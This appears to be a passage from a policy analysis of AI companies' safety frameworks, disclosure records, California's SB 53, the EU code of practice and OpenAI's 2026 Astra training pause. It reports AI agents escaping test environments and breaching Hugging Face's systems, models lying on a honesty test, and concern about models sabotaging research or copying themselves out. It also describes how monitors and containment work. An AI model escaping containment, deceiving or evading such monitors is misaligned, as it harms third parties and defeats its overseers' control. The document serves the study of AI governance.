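A framework's wording determines whether anyone can catch a company breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate," which companies often used about major steps like pausing development. Google DeepMind's framework includes the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary." A company that writes only that it may consider halting training at a certain threshold can carry on without breaking its word. Nobody can then prove decoupling, because there is no firm policy to compare with the practice.

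Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because companies are writing rules for models that do not exist yet, and a rigid rule might require a useless safeguard or forbid a better one. Companies could keep some flexibility if an outside auditor checked what they did, and the study gave credit on some criteria for inviting one. Without audits or firm wording, outsiders have to trust the company's judgment.

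### How disclosure changed between 2023 and 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a longer record of what companies tell the public. Researchers from Stanford and other universities give each company one point for every indicator, out of 100, on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it.

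| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, and researchers' searches for the other six |

The rise in 2024 happened partly because the index's researchers asked companies for information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators when they submitted their reports. Some disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. The index therefore changed what companies disclosed, at least for a year, although it had no legal power over them.

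The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Leaving these out gives an average for the nine returning companies of

(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) ÷ 9 ≈ 49.

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the 17-point drop. Stricter indicators and the departure of some companies scored in 2024 could explain part of the rest.

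Other findings are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the top three companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the two companies' information themselves.

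Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower than before. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. Stricter indicators applied to all of them, so the size of Mistral's and Meta's losses probably reflects their own choices. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, scored higher. IBM's 95 was the highest score in the history of the index, so other companies can't easily argue that most of this information is impossible to disclose.

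All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. That would also explain why a promise of openness has a limited effect once a company has published enough to escape criticism.

A low score does not mean that a company's models are dangerous, because much of the index concerns matters such as copyright, labor and energy. Most companies did disclose tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the answers may appear more capable than it is.

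### Safety reports that came late or not at all

A developer usually describes its safety tests in a model card or system card, a report that accompanies a new model. In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes reports, but did not publish its system card until weeks later. In late March Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, though it advertised the model as its most capable.

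Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House such reports in 2023 and made similar promises in a G7 code of conduct and at Seoul. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming." It did not answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

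A six-page card appeared about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked important results, such as whether testers could get instructions for biological weapons. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments. It described the release as a preview and said a fuller technical report would come with the final version. It planned to publish only one full safety report for each family of models.

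That explanation is weak because a model can do the same harm whether or not the company calls it finished. Anyone could use the preview through Google's website, and Google was offering the model to American college students. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter.

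OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released that April. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. This defense has some basis in the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the best already released. But Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model for which it had published a safety evaluation. Without a new report, outsiders could not tell whether the improvements had brought new dangers.

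Meta published a card for Llama 4 that month, but experts criticized it for being as short as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card, although Stelling and colleagues note that the company had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

These cases are clear evidence about disclosure but weaker evidence about safety testing. Google may have finished its tests before the launch, as it said, and been slow to write them up. Bankston thought it more likely that the company was still testing or had decided to hold back results until the final release. Transformer complained that, without a model card, nobody outside Google could know whether the company had tested the model at all.

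Publicity may have helped a little, since Google released the card about a week after Fortune published Nolan and Kahn's story. But Google had already said a card was coming, and people had been using the model for weeks by the time it was released.

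## September 2025 to July 2026: Frameworks gain legal force while promises to pause are weakened

Until 2025, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California changed that with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act had begun to impose similar duties in August 2025. But in the same period, Anthropic and other leading developers weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe.

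### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then to follow it. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, lists the topics the framework must cover, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and makes sure its staff comply. The law lets the company decide how to handle each topic. The company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

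Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from certain events, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is so narrow that a company might not have to report that a foreign government had stolen its best model, because the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the office publishes only anonymized yearly summaries. Researchers therefore cannot use the reports to judge a particular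 company in the way that King and Lenox used chemical plants' reports of toxic releases.

The law also protects employees who work on risk and report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. These provisions may matter more than the incident reports, because employees are often the only people who can see whether a company follows its framework.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that this penalty deters nobody and notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A long breach might count as many violations, but no court has yet decided how to count them.

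SB 53 does not make companies liable for harm their models cause. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the basic design, in which companies choose their own practices and disclose the evidence for them while the government checks their claims. But it also says that California needs stronger means of evaluating models and still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

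New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. The Illinois law also requires independent audits.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but it gives few details about how. The EU's code of practice describes how to do this more fully. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

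The code is soft law, and signing it is voluntary. Signing makes it easier to satisfy the Act because a company can point to the code to show that it complies. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The code's chapter on safety and security covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories must give the AI Office their framework, report on a model's risks before releasing it, and report serious incidents. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which amounts to a promise to stop if they don't, although each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

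The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The duties for new models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office said that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

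A regulator normally requests documents and discusses changes with a company long before fining it, so the four months from August to December 2026 are too short to show how strictly the AI Office will enforce the code.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from eight for the previous version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High for the first time.

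OpenAI added safeguards against customers who might use the model for hacking. It monitored conversations, restricted suspicious accounts and required some users to prove their identity. The dispute was instead about the danger that the model itself might sabotage OpenAI's research or copy itself out of the company's systems while staff were using it.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards that its framework required against this second danger. SB 53 had made the framework binding, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although the company also called its own wording "ambiguous." The two readings were:

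- **The Midas Project:** High cybersecurity ability → safeguards required
- **OpenAI:** High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy → safeguards required

Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's reading makes some technical sense, because a model that can break into a computer but soon loses track of its goal is unlikely to carry out a long, secret act of sabotage. But OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework "could give the impression" that High cybersecurity ability was enough, and promised to make its meaning more explicit in a later version.

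Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and found no ambiguity in them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is a fair criticism, because a company that explains its rule only when it releases the model can choose the meaning that allows the release.

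OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. Some evidence in the system card supports its conclusion, such as the model's failure to solve any of the challenges in an outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyberattacks. But CAISI, the US government's testing center, saw the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours, which counts against the conclusion.

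OpenAI also handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no clear evidence of that autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, the safeguards would probably have been required even on its own reading.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against the company's wishes. But OpenAI reviewed this use after the fact, and it acknowledged that the monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal use.

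### What officials did

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex and does not appear to have taken any public action over it, so the Midas Project's reading has never been tested in court. In September 2026, the group made a second allegation, that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

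That month the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over separate incidents involving its AI agents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. In November the state sued OpenAI over the incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 addresses similar wrongs, but the complaint's title page cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

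Those older laws could make published frameworks matter in a way that SB 53 alone does not. Kumayama and colleagues point out that a company's framework may also be subject to California's false advertising law. A company with a vague framework could still face a case for boasting about its careful testing.

### How vague wording weakens the law

SB 53 mostly holds a company to whatever it has written, so the attorney general has to establish what a promise meant before proving that the company broke it. Suppose one developer promises to delay releasing any model that helps novices complete more than 20 percent of the steps in a weapons test until it has stronger safeguards. Another promises to "consider appropriate measures" if a model gives novices meaningful help. Both then release models that help novices complete 30 percent of the steps, without adding safeguards. Although the models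 are equally dangerous, probably only the first developer has broken the law.

Google faced a dispute over a similar phrase in its framework, which calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance." On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. It later said that it had also done further safety tests and found the model safe to launch.

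A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that the older evaluations covered a different model. Google had not confirmed this. Even without that inference, most people would call a rise from 31 to 85 percent material, but the phrase doesn't specify how large a change must be to count.

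Precise promises are easier to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could compare the result with the limit. A later xAI model lied 49 percent of the time. The limit may have had some effect, or xAI may have learned to get just under it.

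A company that is legally required to follow its own framework therefore has a reason to leave out numbers and firm commitments. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires a company, at minimum, to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended this flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set best practices. The concern is reasonable, but lawmakers could require every framework to contain clear thresholds without choosing the thresholds themselves.

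### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back a model until adequate safeguards were in place, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations.

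Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it had activated in 2025. The change affects how it will handle more dangerous models. It now makes any promise to delay such a model conditional on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it has the lead |
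| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anthropic is in a close race with competitors whose safeguards are weak | No commitment to delay |

The policy describes the first three situations, and the fourth follows from what it leaves out. A model is "highly capable" here if, for example, it could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

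Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of public document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving the company's safeguards. The goals include finding more weaknesses in its own systems than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty do, and keeping central records of AI development that it can search for suspicious behavior by staff or models. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will grade its progress openly.

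The other is a risk report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. A report must explain how dangerous the company's models are with its safeguards in place, and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If they decide to go ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

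Anthropic also promised a third-party audit, about once a year, of whether it follows the policy's procedures. Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers would see a nearly complete version and could publish their criticisms, but they could not stop a release.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests often gave uncertain results, as they had for Opus 4, and these results did little to persuade governments or other companies to act.

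Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly. It had hoped that by the time models became very dangerous, the world would recognize the danger and coordinate a response. Instead, it wrote, policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level.

Finally, some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

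### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

Critics say the change proves that companies keep voluntary promises only until doing so becomes expensive. Gallagher notes that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that training a leading model takes billions of dollars, and that the investors who provide the money will not accept a long delay.

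Anthropic's policy had always allowed the board to approve changes, so this change broke no rules, and Anthropic made it before any model had forced it to pause. But people had relied on the earlier promise because it applied when stopping would hurt the company. Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which companies promised to stop in the extreme case, with no exception for a close race.

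Anthropic's main defense is that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe. The argument depends on how the other companies respond, as a made-up example shows. Suppose four careless developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth, more careful developer has a 0.5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

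1 − 0.98^4 × 0.995 ≈ 8.2%.

If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%.

The pause lowers the total risk a little. But if it also raises each other developer's risk from 2 percent to more than about 2.12 percent, the total ends up higher than before. This could happen if the careful developer's safety research had been helping the others, or if its conduct had put pressure on them. A pause could also reduce the others' risk, since a leading company that stopped its own work and explained why might persuade governments to act. Nobody knows the real figures, so the example supports Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could backfire but does not show that one would.

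Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, offered a different defense. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Staff have a strong reason not to find a danger if finding it would force the company to stop. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Removing the penalty for finding a danger could make the company's risk reports more candid, but it also allows a company to report a serious danger accurately and carry on.

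Anthropic's conduct after the change gives the defense some support. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, found thousands of unknown software flaws and could write programs to exploit them. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, and in June it publicly released a version with more safeguards, called Fable 5. The company therefore held back a dangerous model even though its policy no longer contained an unconditional promise to do so. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe enough to release, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

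The new policy's regular risk reports are an improvement, because the old policy could leave the public unsure how much danger remained once a model was released. But the reports are a poor substitute for a promise to stop when competition gives a company the strongest reason to continue.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous levels. The reviewers pointed to OpenAI's exception for cases where a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model, and thought Google DeepMind had effectively canceled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

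The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, which the institute collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
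| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI gets a C in the institute's table but a C+ in its text. A C+ stands for 2.3 points, which the company narrowly missed. Anthropic's framework has the best grade even after version 3.0, because the reviewers valued its detailed thresholds and plans for outside review.

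The index is better at showing what companies disclose than how safe they are. The institute had to assume that companies' statements were true, and it could not assess important practices such as the security of model weights. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

Each reviewer gave letter grades in their areas of expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed or whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's score. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 is too small to matter.

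The institute also campaigns on AI policy. It organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be shown to be safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is the company's stance on safety laws. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's policy positions. If all the indicators in an area counted equally, the one on the statement would make up one tenth of that area's grade and less than 2 percent of the overall grade, which is too little to explain the low scores.

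Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, whose general counsel criticized OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. This is a reason for caution about the grades, because they depend on the reviewers' judgment. The finding on pause promises depends less on their views, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks.

### Whether legal duties improved the frameworks

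The same index contains evidence that the laws helped. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers the risks of a model manipulating people or working against its developers, as well as the company's internal use of its models. Meta added detail on how it identifies risks, although it had refused to sign the EU's code. The laws are a plausible cause, since all five companies sell in both California and Europe. But the companies had updated their frameworks before any law required it, and more capable models created new risks for the frameworks to cover.

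There is also evidence that legal duties encouraged companies to promise less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. On this account, the legally binding document was vaguer than the voluntary one. The Midas Project is a party to several of these disputes, so its description is not neutral. But version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy confirms that Anthropic separates its voluntary and legal commitments. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it will handle legal requirements that differ or go further in separate documents.

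The law is less likely to have caused the weakening of pause promises. OpenAI announced its exception for competitors' releases in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic changed its policy after the law took effect, but by then it had a separate document for legal compliance, so fear of a fine gave it little reason to weaken the voluntary one. It cited competition and too little government action. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

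The laws seem to have made frameworks longer and more complete, while competition weakened their central promise to pause. SB 53 could not prevent this because it lets companies change their frameworks as long as they do so openly. The EU's code goes further by requiring signatories to proceed only when they find the risks acceptable, but it also relies on standards the companies write.

Audits such as those in Illinois can establish whether a company did what it promised, which might have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. But a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily. Gallagher compares this with financial accounting, in which a separate board writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and auditors check companies against those standards. AI has no such board, and in March 2026 the White House proposed overriding state AI laws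 without replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

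## July to December 2026: OpenAI's training pause and a new round of pledges

OpenAI had weakened its promise to halt work on dangerous models but had not removed it, and in the summer of 2026 the company acted on it. In July, during internal testing, OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training and announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of OpenAI's framework.

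Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about its models' cybersecurity long before the breach. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is accurate, OpenAI had a procedure for rating its models, but staff who thought the testing itself was unsafe could not slow it down.

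### The pause by date

Astra had no part in the breach, but OpenAI dealt with both problems at once. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after concluding that it could not rule out a Critical rating. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

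| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| July, just after the breach | Stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before resuming it |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
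| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and described the safeguards for its release |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Some of OpenAI's smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The other details come from OpenAI. The company disclosed the two-week pause after it had ended, so the public could not have checked it while it lasted.

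### What OpenAI added and what it cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two main changes to the company's research systems. The first was stronger isolation, so that a single security failure would not let a model reach the internet or the company's other networks.

The second was much wider monitoring. Detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

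OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running it. At that rate, a company that needs 10,000 chips to run a model during training and tests would need about 2,000 more to monitor it. The estimate does not cover all of OpenAI's computing, and the figure varies widely between kinds of work.

The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no dollar figure. Its posts did not include the large run's original planned start date, so outsiders cannot work out how long the delay lasted. Even so, stopping training and using computing power for monitoring are changes in practice, whereas most of the points that companies earned under the 2023 White House pledge required only a published document.

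### The conditions for releasing Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a Critical model needs safeguards against people using it for attacks and against the model acting without authorization.

To deal with the first, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model, refused 59 percent. An attacker who tried many phrasings could still sometimes get past Astra, so OpenAI also used separate classifiers and monitored accounts. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

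For the second danger, OpenAI built tests with very hard tasks and tempting targets that the model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

OpenAI judged for itself that these safeguards were good enough. It had promised in August to let government agencies and selected safety organizations test Astra, but no outside body had the power to block the release.

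### Whether the framework caused the pause

The best evidence for the framework is that OpenAI wrote the rule in 2023, when it named the Critical level and tied it to a halt in development. In 2026 the company announced the finding about Astra within a day and acted before its tests were conclusive. It also didn't invoke its exception for competitors' releases, although Anthropic's Mythos had been finding and exploiting software flaws since April.

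But much of the pause began before the finding or applied to models that were not Critical. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the breach, and in September it said the two-week training pause also came after the breach. That pause covered its newest models in general. The company also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework."

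The monitoring rules help to roughly separate the effects of the framework from those of the breach. OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Critical threshold cannot explain this rule, because GPT-5.6 Sol was rated only High. OpenAI added a requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools after deciding that the model might be Critical. The framework probably led to that extra requirement and to the restrictions on Astra's release, and the breach probably led to most of the other changes.

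The breach is also evidence against the framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. All of this happened while the framework was in force, with models that the company had rated below Critical. Requiring the strictest containment only at the top level gives little protection if models below that level can already escape.

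Publicity may have been a motive too. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, and an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office (2026) on 10 August described lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, so OpenAI had good reason to show that it could restrain itself. Announcing that a model may be too good at hacking also advertises the model. Still, a company interested only in its image could have announced a pause without paying for so much monitoring.

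Legal exposure is harder to dismiss as a reason for the pause. Since January, SB 53 had required OpenAI to follow its own published framework, so the promise to halt was no longer purely voluntary. The law's fines are small next to the cost of delaying a leading model, but OpenAI also faced claims over the breach. Duball reports a class action alleging that OpenAI violated California's computer-access law, and the state sued in November. Both cases came after the pause began, though OpenAI's lawyers would have seen the risk earlier.

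Finally, OpenAI may have given up little by pausing. The chips for the large run could have been late, or Astra could always have been due in September. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, since few businesses would want to give an agent access to their systems after reading about Hugging Face.

Dated internal documents could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Document that would support it |
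|---|---|
| The framework | Records of the August decision showing that leaders had planned to continue until the Safety Advisory Group raised the Critical threshold |
| The breach | July orders to stop training that applied to all advanced models and did not mention Astra's test results |
| Publicity | Messages in which communications staff proposed the pause or chose its length |
| Legal exposure | Advice about SB 53 or damages that reached leaders before they decided |
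| Commercial timing | Launch plans and chip schedules from June that already put Astra's release in September |

The June schedules would be the most useful because they would show what OpenAI was planning before either the breach or the finding, which is the closest available evidence of what it would have done without them. The lawsuits might reveal some of these documents, although legal advice usually stays confidential. An auditor with access to the company's records could see them much sooner.

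Comparing OpenAI with other developers would not show whether its framework influenced the pause, because the companies would have had different reasons to pause even if their frameworks had been identical. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that OpenAI's was the only recently reported case in which a model had escaped from a closed test. In the others, someone had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

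The evidence so far suggests that the framework led OpenAI to make a costly change in how it handled one model, at a time when the company was already under the greatest pressure to act. Skeptics of pause promises would have predicted a worse result. The rule has not yet been tested when OpenAI is under little pressure to stop and a rival is about to launch.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

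Anthropic had replaced its own promise to pause with regular risk reports, and in October outsiders published a review of one. The report came out on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low." (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.)

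Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop many kinds of harm. If a model did have severe hidden misalignment, however, the company considered it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR. They saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one, but no other internal evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

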